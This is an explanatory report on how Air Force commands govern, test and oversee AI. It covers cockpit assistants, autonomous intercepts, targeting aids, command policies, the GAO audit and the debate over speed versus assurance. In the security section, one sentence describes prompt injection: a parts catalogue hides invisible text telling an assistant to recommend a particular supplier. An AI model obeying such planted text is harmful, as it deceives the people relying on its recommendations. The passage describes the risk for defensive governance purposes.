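AFMC's Test Pilot School has tested an AI assistant for emergencies. When a warning light comes on, a pilot normally looks through checklists and manuals to find out what is wrong. Stanford University engineers built an iPad program that searches those documents and returns guidance within seconds. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes how twenty-four of the school's pilots flew a Learjet through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without it.

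Comparing each pilot's flights with and without the assistant is a good design because it keeps differences in skill between pilots from affecting the comparison. It works best if half the pilots start with the assistant, since they may all do better on their second flight. The researchers set out to measure workload, decisions and how well pilots diagnosed the failure. In January 2026 they were still analysing the results.

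The school also tests AI that flies aircraft. In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62, a modified fighter used for research, made 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, but this agent used a real infrared sensor, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The tests showed that the AI can intercept a live jet but did not compare it with human pilots. A success rate also can't be calculated without knowing how many intercepts the agent attempted.

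Pilots may not accept such help even if it works. The War Zone reported that in a test several years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### How much harm a mistake could do

The uses differ most in how long people have to notice an error, and in whether they can undo it.

| Mistake | Chance to catch it | Result if nobody does |
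|---|---|---|
| Wrong speed limit in a draft test plan | Engineers' review before the flight | The crew may exceed a safe limit |
| False alarm about a healthy part | A check of the evidence or the part itself | Wasted hours and a wasted spare |
| No warning about a failing part | The next scheduled inspection | A breakdown, possibly in flight |
| Unsuitable weapon or wrong target | Minutes or seconds before an attack | A failed mission, or the deaths of people nobody meant to attack |

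Drafting is the safest use as long as engineers read the drafts carefully. In maintenance, a missed failure leaves the crew no worse off than before PANDA, provided mechanics keep up their usual inspections. The danger grows if a unit trusts the forecasts enough to drop some of those inspections, though much of the saving would come from dropping them. A unit would be sensible to drop an inspection only once it has good evidence of how often the models miss that failure.

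In targeting, careful checking uses up much of the time that the AI saves. In DASH 2, the AI produced ten options in about 8 seconds, while a crew took 16 minutes to produce three by hand. An officer who spent a minute checking each of the AI's options would need just over ten minutes in all. If she checked only the first, she would need little more than a minute, but she would be trusting the AI to have ranked the best option first.

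In DASH 3, fewer than half of the plans people made were viable. An AI that was reliably better could save lives on both sides, and refusing to use it would then do harm. But an average score is not enough to justify using it on real targets, because it counts a plan that fails when a tanker arrives late the same as one that sends a missile into the wrong building.

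## How do other Air Force commands govern AI and data?

Two other major commands published AI and data policies in 2026 that are publicly available in full, so they are useful to compare with AFMC's plan. Air Combat Command issued an instruction in May that mostly assigns duties, and Air Education and Training Command issued guidance in August that mostly sets targets.

### Whom Air Combat Command's instruction binds

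General Adrian Spain, who leads Air Combat Command, signed the instruction. It covers all the command's units, from headquarters directorates to squadrons, and contractors whose contracts oblige them to follow Air Force rules. The Air National Guard, Air Force Reserve Command and the Space Force are exempt. The exemption matters for shared data because Guard squadrons fly some of the same fighters as Air Combat Command. An engineer studying failures across a whole fleet could get well-labelled records from an Air Combat Command squadron but have no assurance that a Guard squadron's records are equally well labelled, except where department-wide rules apply.

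Air Combat Command's instruction is mandatory, but some of its requirements are easier to waive than others. The Air Force marks many of its rules with a tier that shows who can waive them. Waiving a T-0 rule requires approval from outside the Air Force, while a wing commander can usually waive a T-3 rule. Following higher policy is a T-0 requirement. Meeting the Pentagon's minimum standards for labelling data is T-2, so a waiver normally needs approval from the command's headquarters. Mapping how data moves between systems is T-3.

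The rule on registering AI use cases has no waiver tier. A unit seeking an exemption would probably go through the Command AI Officer, who handles AI waivers between units and the Department of the Air Force.

### A board, an office and the stewards

Air Combat Command divides the work among three groups:

- **The Data & AI Board**, made up mainly of the command's directors, is the highest authority. It seeks funding, gives decisions on waivers when a unit wants a second opinion, and has the final word in disputes, including disagreements over what a term means.
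- **The Command Data & AI Office** does the daily work. One officer handles data and another handles AI, and each is the command's single contact with the department's chief data and AI officer. The office must also write a data dictionary for the command and set up a platform with a model registry and logs for tracing misuse.
- **Stewards** look after data and AI in the units. Commanders appoint them from any specialty, and can add the role to a person's existing job.

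Much depends on the stewards, and the command may have asked too much of them. An AI steward is supposed to watch for bias, security threats, privacy violations and ethical problems, and to confirm that the AI delivers what its developers promised. A maintenance officer with an afternoon a week for the role couldn't do all of that well. The command also describes the stewards' duties as "best practices" in an instruction whose first page makes compliance mandatory, so it is unclear whether a steward who skips a duty has broken a rule.

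The Board treats risk differently from the department's own board, which must now concentrate on removing barriers. Air Combat Command also wants to avoid bureaucracy, but it opens its chapter on governance bodies with managing risk and lets everyone involved raise a risk. It also repeats the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the last principle, staff are expected to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. An officer who wants to stop a faulty tool will find more support here than in the department's April strategy.

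How much control people must keep over AI is less clear. The command accepts three arrangements, which it takes from Air Force doctrine:

- With a human in the loop, the machine recommends and a person decides.
- With a human on the loop, the machine's recommendation goes ahead unless a person vetoes it.
- With a human out of the loop, the machine decides and nobody can override it.

The instruction doesn't specify which tasks may use which arrangement, so a commander would need more guidance before choosing one for a weapon. The third arrangement can be compatible with the duty to switch off misbehaving systems. For example, the crew of an automatic missile defence might have no time to veto each shot but still be able to turn the whole system off.

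### What needs approval, and what is off limits

The instruction requires few approvals in advance. The Board advises on and approves the rules that numbered air forces (the large formations between the command and its wings) write to carry out data and AI governance. Any unit that adds to the instruction must first coordinate the addition with the command's data and AI office.

The firmest restriction is that AI contracts must bar vendors from training or fine-tuning foundation models on government-supplied data without the government's explicit prior consent. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Without the clause, a company could use combat records it received for one job to improve a product it sells to everyone.

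A broader clause would serve AFMC better, because this wording might not cover a small model that a company built from scratch to predict pump failures. Air Combat Command also refers its buyers to an AI acquisitions guidebook from March 2024. The Department of the Air Force says the guidebook covers data, finance, contracting, testing and law, but only people with a military identity card can open it.

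Air Combat Command promotes the Pentagon's GenAI.mil website as the designated platform for generative AI and wants units to retire older and experimental systems. It also intends to centralise the development of its own models. These measures do not ban other chatbots, but a squadron that had built its own would have trouble justifying the expense.

The instruction contains almost no numbers. The yearly assessments cover how units test their models and whether they notice when a model's performance declines, but commanders and staff assess their own organisations, and nobody has set a passing score. The instruction also provides no funding, though commanders must report resource shortages up the chain to the Board.

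### Air Education and Training Command's 28 objectives

Air Education and Training Command's *2026 AETC Information Technology, Data, and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategic Guidance* (2026), which its commander signed on 17 August, sets 28 objectives in only 12 pages. Each objective has a measure of success and a headquarters office responsible for it. The command groups the objectives into seven "lines of effort", a military term for related work towards one aim.

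| Line of effort | Example of a target | Responsible office |
|---|---|---|
| Modernise IT | Networks at key training sites available 99.9% of the time | Operations and communications |
| Spend better on IT | 25% less redundant IT spending within 24 months | Plans, programmes and requirements |
| Connect and secure systems | 40% less time to get security approval for new software | Operations and communications |
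| Manage data | 75% of the command's data collected automatically by fiscal year 2028 | Command Data Office |
| Strengthen analytics and AI | 90% of the most important data graded "AI-Ready" | Analysis and assessments |
| Teach data and AI literacy | All graduates of basic and technical training show baseline data literacy | Operations and communications |
| Use AI to speed up training | 20% less time to train technical specialists with AI-assisted teaching | Analysis and assessments |

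Of the 28 measures, 24 either set a number or apply to every case. That makes the guidance much easier to check than the department's *Data Strategy*, which has no numerical targets. For example, an auditor could check a network's logs against the 99.9% availability target, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year.

Deadlines are rarer, with only six objectives having one, either 24 months or fiscal year 2028. The objectives also lack starting figures, so someone has to measure redundant spending before anyone can cut it by a quarter.

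The command could meet some targets without improving much. It wants a "measurable increase" in the number of pilots it produces with AI scheduling, and one extra pilot would meet that target. Cutting a 100-day course to 80 days helps only if the graduates are as good as before, and the target doesn't cover how good they are, though a separate objective tracks students' scores. The command also wants to identify everyone with advanced AI skills, but it can't know how many people it has missed.

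In August, the tasks had not yet been set. The responsible offices had 90 days from the guidance's publication to write implementation plans with tasks, schedules, resources and risks. If the guidance came out on 17 August, the plans were due by 15 November 2026. It is unclear whether the offices met that deadline.

Those plans are also supposed to separate measures of performance, which track whether staff did the work (such as installing an AI scheduler at every flying school), from measures of effectiveness, which track whether the work achieved anything (such as producing more pilots). AFMC would do well to copy this, because most of what a command can easily count, including registered use cases and completed courses, is a measure of performance.

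### Paying for new systems by dropping old ones

Air Education and Training Command plans to pay for new systems with savings from old ones, an approach it calls "offset-to-modernize". An IT Investment Review Board can refuse money to projects that don't meet its standards, or move the money elsewhere. Buyers must consider software as a service, which a supplier runs and the command rents, before other options.

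In a hypothetical example, ten bases each pay $300,000 a year for their own scheduling program, or $3 million in all. One shared service would cost $1.2 million a year, so the command would eventually save $1.8 million a year. But the bases can't stop scheduling while they switch, so they might run both systems for a year. The command would then pay $4.2 million that year, $1.2 million more than before, and would recover the extra cost about eight months into the second year.

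The plan is sensible for a command whose bases have bought several versions of the same tool. It also gives staff who want new tools a reason to look for old ones to close. But the command would have to pay the bills before it saw the savings, so it would need to start with systems it can shut down cheaply or find money elsewhere for the first year.

Higher headquarters can also block the savings, because they sometimes require the command to keep a system it considers redundant. The command will then ask for a waiver and try to keep the money, but it doesn't control the Air Force's budget, and a headquarters that sees spare funds may want them back. The guidance is also inconsistent about the amount. In one place the command aims to cut project overheads and the cost of old systems by "up to 25 percent", and in another it aims to cut overheads by at least 25%.

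AFMC should be careful about copying this. A training base can replace a scheduling program over a summer, but the old databases at a repair depot may hold the only history of a missile or aircraft that will fly for decades more. AFMC would have to move and check those records before closing such a system, which could use up several years of savings.

### The three documents compared

"Unknown" in this table means no public information was found about that part of AFMC's plan, though the plan itself may well cover it.

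| | Air Combat Command, May 2026 | Air Education and Training Command, August 2026 | AFMC, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory instruction, with some rules open to waiver | Commander's signed guidance; not an instruction | Unknown |
| Named owners | A board, two command officers, commanders and stewards | A headquarters office for each objective | Unknown |
| Deadlines | Yearly assessments and charter reviews, but no completion dates | 90 days for implementation plans; time limits for six objectives | Unknown |
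| Measures | Yearly self-assessment without targets | One for each of 28 objectives, mostly numerical | Unknown |
| Funding | None attached; units report shortfalls | Savings from closing old systems | Unknown |
| Registration of AI | Required for all use cases and models | Not mentioned | Reportedly required in CLARA; details unknown |
| Training | Stewards must train; minimum requirements still to be set | Literacy for all new graduates; certificates for 10% of a "targeted workforce" | Covered, but requirements unknown |

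A squadron commander can learn from Air Combat Command's public instruction whom to appoint and whom to call, but not what counts as good enough. Staff at a training base can learn from the other public document what the headquarters wants to achieve by 2028, but they may have to wait for the implementation plans to learn what to do. AFMC published its strategy and implementation plan together, so it had the chance to explain both its goals and what people should do to meet them.

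### Should each command write its own rules?

The best case for separate documents is that the commands use AI for very different work. Air Education and Training Command requires human oversight of any AI that affects a person's career progression or certification. This is an obvious rule for an organisation that decides who becomes a pilot, and Air Combat Command's instruction has no equivalent. AFMC would need rules about manufacturers' technical data that would be of little use to a fighter squadron. One document covering all three commands would probably be very long or too vague to help anyone.

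Higher levels of government also want commands to have this freedom. The Pentagon's 2023 adoption strategy set out a decentralised approach to AI, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon's CDAO Developing Guidance To Implement New AI Strategy*. The follow-up guidance was to consist of best practices instead of a traditional implementation plan. The "federated approach" that a department spokesperson described to GovCIO Media in 2026 continues this policy. These statements are evidence of what officials intended, but not of how well the approach has worked.

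The best evidence against separate rules comes from the commands themselves. Air Combat Command blames a lack of cohesive data policy for isolated stores of data, inefficiency and uneven quality. Air Education and Training Command says fragmented data and duplicated analysis hold it back. Both are describing their own units, but commands that set separate rules could easily repeat the problem on a larger scale.

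Other commands may have started building tools that overlap with the department's. Air Combat Command is writing its own data dictionary, and Air Education and Training Command is building its own data platform and AI "sandbox", a protected environment for developing and testing models. Meanwhile, the department is planning a central catalogue and common pipelines. Air Education and Training Command also wants all approved AI models to be developed and tested in its sandbox. Taken literally, this would mean rebuilding a model that AFMC had already tested. Air Education and Training Command probably means only its own models, but a cautious official might apply the requirement to AFMC's too.

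Different dictionaries could cause errors that are hard to spot. Suppose one command counts a pump's operating hours only while the aircraft is in the air, and another counts them whenever the engines are running. Each flies 1,000 missions and has 30 pump failures. The first records 1,500 hours, or one failure every 50 hours. The second records 1,900 hours for the same flying, or one failure about every 63 hours. An AFMC engineer who combined the records would conclude that the second command's pumps were more reliable, and a model trained on them could learn the same mistake.

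Separate documents can also leave people unaware of duties they share. The department's 2024 memorandum on registering AI probably applies to training bases too, but their staff wouldn't learn that from their own command's guidance. Training could overlap as well, because an airman who earns a data certificate at a training base might have to prove the same skills again at a depot unless AFMC accepts the certificate.

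Air Combat Command's units often have to follow outside data standards, such as those of the system that records aircraft maintenance. The command lets them keep those standards if they register their datasets in an authorised central registry and meet the Pentagon's minimum rules for labels. This is a reasonable compromise, and commands could treat each other in much the same way, with common definitions, labels, registration and certificates for whatever they exchange, and local rules for the rest.

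No independent audit appears to have compared commands that write their own AI rules with those that rely on the department's, so the choice depends on arguments like these. On balance, they seem to favour separate documents with a shared dictionary. AFMC would gain more from that dictionary than most commands because it repairs equipment for the others and has to make sense of all their records.

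## Who checks that the AI is safe and lawful?

No single office approves AI at AFMC. A cybersecurity official decides whether a tool may run on the network, testers check whether it works, and lawyers review it if it is a weapon or part of one. The unit that owns the tool is supposed to monitor it once staff are using it. The Pentagon can't waive the few checks that statutes require, but most come from policy, and its Barrier Removal Board has been able to waive those since January 2026.

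Any provisions on risk and testing in AFMC's November plan aren't public. The checks below come from higher levels of government, so they apply to the command's AI whatever the plan adds.

### Which checks are binding?

| Check | Where the duty comes from | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Security authorisation | Federal information-security law, with the detailed procedure in policy | The official who signs can accept risks; the Barrier Removal Board can waive procedure |
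| Operational testing of major weapon programmes | Statute | Congress |
| Testing of other AI | Mostly Pentagon and Air Force policy | Officials named in each rule, or the Barrier Removal Board |
| Legal review of weapons | Pentagon policy that carries out the law of war | Nobody can waive the law of war itself |
| Senior approval of autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive of January 2023 | The deputy secretary, for an urgent military need |
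| Safeguards for high-impact AI | White House memorandum of April 2025 | The Pentagon's chief AI officer, one system at a time |
| Monitoring during use | Mostly Pentagon and command policy | Usually the authority that wrote the rule |

Software normally needs an authorisation to operate before it can run on an Air Force network. The Air Force routinely takes three to six months to grant one, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a naval officer's study of how the services buy AI.

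AI creates new risks for the security officials to check. Many government chatbots search a collection of documents and then pass the relevant ones to a language model. Collins (2026) explains in *Why Multi-Level Security Is Critical in the Air Force's Push* that if the search ignores classification, the chatbot could show an analyst a secret document she isn't cleared to read. Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material the AI will read. For example, a parts catalogue could contain invisible text telling an assistant to recommend one supplier.

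Congress covered such threats in the annual defence act signed on 18 December 2025. According to Courtney, the act gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a policy on AI security and governance. It also required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026, which would develop common standards for testing AI models and using them ethically. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these duties, but it might be able to waive individual rules that the Pentagon writes to fulfil them.

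A secure tool can still give wrong answers. AFMC's Test Center does much of the testing that shows whether a system meets its specification. For major programmes, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which is outside AFMC, then has ordinary crews try the system in realistic conditions. This second test is more independent, because the Test Center belongs to the same command as the Life Cycle Management Center, which buys many of the systems the Test Center examines.

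A Pentagon manual on testing AI requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could score well by memorising the answers. Testers can use the results in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. But Courtney finds that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force approved a model that monitors aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's case.

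It takes a lot of testing to show that errors are rare. Suppose a depot asks an AI assistant for the correct torque in 300 typical cases, chosen at random, and it gets them all right. The depot can be 95% confident only that the assistant is wrong less than about once in 100 cases. To show with the same confidence that it is wrong less than once in 1,000, the depot would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row. The depot should repeat the test whenever the supplier replaces the model. A computer could rerun the questions overnight, so it would be worth paying experts once to prepare a good set of answers and keeping that set hidden from the supplier.

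### When the AI is part of a weapon

Pentagon policy requires a legal review of new weapons. The lawyers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials must also approve many weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approval but not the legal review. The January 2026 strategy ordered the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (CDAO) to align existing AI policy with it, so these procedures may change.

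Software that only advises an officer may fall outside both reviews because it isn't a weapon. That could include the MASH experiment's tools, which proposed ways to deal with an enemy radar. The law of war still applies to any attack that follows, but a commander might have only minutes to apply it, compared with the weeks lawyers have to review a weapon.

Frequent updates make the lawyers' job harder too. If they approve a system in March and the supplier changes its target-recognition model in April, the March test results may no longer show that the system can tell a fuel truck from a school bus. For weapons, AFMC would be sensible to hold back each new model until testers have repeated at least the tests that the legal review relied on.

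### Watching the AI after approval

Monitoring is easy to neglect because nobody is waiting for the result. The torque assistant might work well for a year, then start giving outdated torque values after the Air Force revises a manual. The depot would catch this by comparing a random sample of answers with the current manual every month. Counting complaints wouldn't be enough, since mechanics can't complain about errors they don't notice.

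The Department of the Air Force's strategy calls for "robust fallback mechanisms" so that work can go on if an AI system fails. At the depot, that could just mean keeping the manuals where mechanics can reach them. The strategy doesn't assign anyone to switch off a tool when its error rate rises. AFMC could name someone for each system and set the error rate at which that person must switch it off.

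### The five ethical principles

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The examples in this table are for an imaginary tool that predicts engine failures.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise judgement and remain answerable for the AI | An engineer decides whether to ground the aircraft |
| Equitable | Developers try to minimise unintended bias | The team checks whether the tool misses more failures at bases with few records |
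| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods | An investigator can find the model version and records behind a prediction |
| Reliable | The AI has defined uses, and testing covers them throughout its life | Nobody uses it on an engine type that testers haven't tried |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behaviour and switch the AI off | Mechanics can return to scheduled inspections |

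Responsible AI is the Pentagon's approach to putting these principles into practice. A 2021 memorandum set out six areas of work, including governance, troops' trust in AI, and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to offices across the Pentagon. GAO notes that the plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust.

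Traceability is the hardest principle to satisfy with commercial AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), when GAO surveyed parts of the Pentagon, the Air Force complained that companies weren't transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Buyers can ask for more information, but even a supplier that hides nothing can't fully explain why a large language model gave a particular answer.

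Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, argued before the January 2026 strategy came out that requiring full explanations would rule out the past five years of generative AI. He would rely on governance, safeguards and risk management instead, MeriTalk reported. That is reasonable for a drafting tool whose output an engineer can check, but if a tool works too fast for anyone to check, testing has to provide nearly all the assurance.

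### What changed in January 2026

The January strategy changed what the Pentagon emphasises in Responsible AI, though it didn't repeal the five principles. The Department of War (2026) rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. It ordered objectivity benchmarks within 90 days and contract language allowing "any lawful use" within 180.

Neither requirement covers whether a model works. A model could be objective and come with no restrictions, yet still miss half the cracked turbine blades it was meant to find. The older principles of reliability and governability cover that. They appear to remain in force, since in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the Pentagon applies all five principles. But they come from a memorandum, so a later secretary can change them, and the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive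 requirements based on them.

The Pentagon has also put the two jobs under one official. In August 2025 it made the CDAO, who oversees Responsible AI, report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Under the January strategy, the same under secretary must establish the Barrier Removal Board. One person can weigh speed against safety, and often should, but staff who objected to a waiver would have to challenge their own boss.

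### Federal rules for high-impact AI

OMB, the White House's budget office, set rules for high-impact AI in memorandum M-25-21. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep people accountable for it, and give those affected a way to appeal where appropriate. The agency must ask users and the public for feedback. It must stop using any system that doesn't comply and has no waiver. Small, temporary pilots can be exempt from these safeguards if the agency tracks them centrally and meets other conditions.

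Some of these rules still apply to the Pentagon, even though it is exempt from the public inventory. M-25-21 does exclude AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence systems, command and control, equipment built into weapons, and classified systems. The category also includes other systems critical to military missions, except routine business applications, which by law include logistics and personnel management.

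This leaves much of AFMC's AI covered by the memorandum. A tool that ranks applicants for civilian jobs at a depot would be covered and would probably count as high-impact. A targeting tool would be exempt. A tool that forecasts failures from unclassified maintenance records is harder to categorize. If it only orders spare parts, it looks like logistics. If the Air Force uses its forecasts to decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly, the tool could be high-impact, but lawyers might argue that it is critical to a military mission and therefore exempt. That change in use could make the tool more dangerous while also removing the federal safeguards.

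### The audit of 14 October 2026

GAO examined how the Pentagon carries out Responsible AI. A Senate committee had asked for the review, and the audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO surveyed ten organisations, including the Air Force and the Space Force, and asked each about one AI use case. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

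| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 of 10 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 of 10 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 didn't know |
| Operational risks | 6 offices had identified some; 4 hadn't |
| Requirements matching the Responsible AI areas of work | 4 said their use case had none |

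GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common these problems are across the Pentagon. It also covered only one use case per organisation, so the Air Force's answers may not describe AFMC. But the organisations knew GAO would examine these cases, and three respondents still couldn't say whether anyone would keep checking the outputs. The organisations answered between June and August 2025, before the January strategy required everyone to move faster.

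The audit's firmest findings are about the CDAO's office, whose Responsible AI Working Council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from across the Pentagon are supposed to solve shared problems there. Officials blamed the gap on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organisations told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. For example, Bot Mutiny reported that Air Force officials building their own governance structure had trouble learning what others were doing. The council has met since, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

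The office was also short of staff, with only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the others while the office was being restructured. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort from 2022 remained unfinished. Three people can write guidance for the whole Pentagon but can't help every command apply it, so commands like AFMC will have to do much of that work themselves.

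GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations by email, though neither has a completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out its earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing. One of those was to set a timeline for defining and identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. The Pentagon had planned to code the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish, and by September 2025 it had not given GAO a further update.

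### The case for moving faster

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls delays in security approval, testing and contracting "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In his January memorandum, he argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has likewise argued that the Pentagon used too little AI in the past (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*).

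The time authorisation takes is the best evidence for their view. Under the January strategy, the latest models should be in use within 30 days of public release. At the Air Force's usual pace, a model released on 1 January would reach staff between April and July. If its supplier brought out a new version every three months, staff might always be at least one version behind. The Barrier Removal Board can help, but it meets monthly, so a team that just missed a meeting could spend most of its 30 days waiting for the next one.

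Chapa blamed incentives for repeated delays to generative AI tools in the Air Force. He said leaders responsible for innovation get credit for moving quickly, while those responsible for cybersecurity get blamed for failures and can avoid them by saying no. He wanted senior leaders to accept more risk and take responsibility for it.

Delay can also lead to the loss of lives or equipment. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" during the combat operation Epic Fury, and that "necessity had been the mother of invention" in getting the service to use available machine-learning tools (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). If the tools were already available, the service might have benefited from them sooner. But this is one commander's account of a success, and a tool that failed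 would be less likely to come up in a speech.

### The case for more assurance

A 2026 law article, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, argues that the January strategy turns oversight from a basic requirement into something officials can negotiate away. Its most practical objection is that "any lawful use" contracts leave the government to manage risks that a supplier's restrictions might have prevented, while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are removing the people who would manage them. Contracting officers must also judge whether a model is objective, but they have no method for doing so. The article argues about likely consequences and doesn't show that a waiver has already caused harm.

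Testing can catch some of the mistakes that military AI makes. In the DASH 2 simulation, for example, the AI failed to account for cloud cover, and a unit that skipped such tests might have found the same fault in combat. According to the GAO survey, even some offices with AI projects under way hadn't identified the operational risks.

Much of the dispute comes from treating all delay alike. The evidence for speed is mostly about security paperwork, while the evidence for caution is mostly about testing and monitoring. Removing a two-month wait for someone to review an authorisation wouldn't reduce safety, but dropping two months of tests on a targeting tool could reduce it greatly. Courtney proposes a tiered certification process that other services could accept, with operational tests that include attacks on the AI. He thinks the Barrier Removal Board isn't enough because it deals with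 obstacles one at a time, after they have already delayed someone.

AFMC could apply the same idea without waiting for a joint standard. It could approve a drafting tool in days if the tool handles no sensitive data and an engineer checks every page, and reserve its testers for software that affects flight safety or weapons. Major General Luke Cropsey made a related argument for starting with narrow uses when he ran the Air Force's battle-management programmes. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators would still know roughly what the right answer should look like and could catch the AI's mistakes.

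### Do airmen trust AI?

No 2026 survey of how much airmen trust AI appears to be public. In most of the reporting, officials, former officials and suppliers explain how to increase that trust. Tucker reported in September that the Air Force's future plans depend on airmen trusting AI, which suggests that leaders don't yet take that trust for granted.

Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, seems readier than most to rely on machines. *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) takes its title from his comparison of machines with human operators. But he also said that simulations and exercises will be key to building pilots' trust in the drones that are to fly alongside crewed fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). An exercise can show a pilot what a drone does when it loses its radio link more convincingly than a briefing can.

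At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt of counter-drone weapons maker Epirus said that airmen facing a drone swarm may have only seconds to act. He wants people to supervise each step at first and eventually just to start the process and step outside it, according to Defense News' *‘It’s not science fiction’* (2026). Hiatt has a commercial reason to want airmen to trust such systems. But he is right that a crew can't review each shot against a swarm, which makes it more important to test the system before the crew depends on it.

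Chapa is more concerned with trust between people. He said staff hide their use of generative AI because they fear being found out. This is also a safety problem, because a reviewer who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote part of a hazard analysis won't know to look for invented references.

A crew can trust an AI too much. Suppose an AI makes 100 suggestions in an exercise, 90 of them good. One crew accepts all 100, while another accepts 85 of the good ones and five of the bad ones. The first crew trusts the AI more, but the second catches half of the AI's mistakes while rejecting five good suggestions. Whether the second crew's result is better depends on what the mistakes would have done. AFMC's Research Laboratory could measure this in its battle-management experiments by planting known errors among the AI's suggestions and recording which ones the crews accept.
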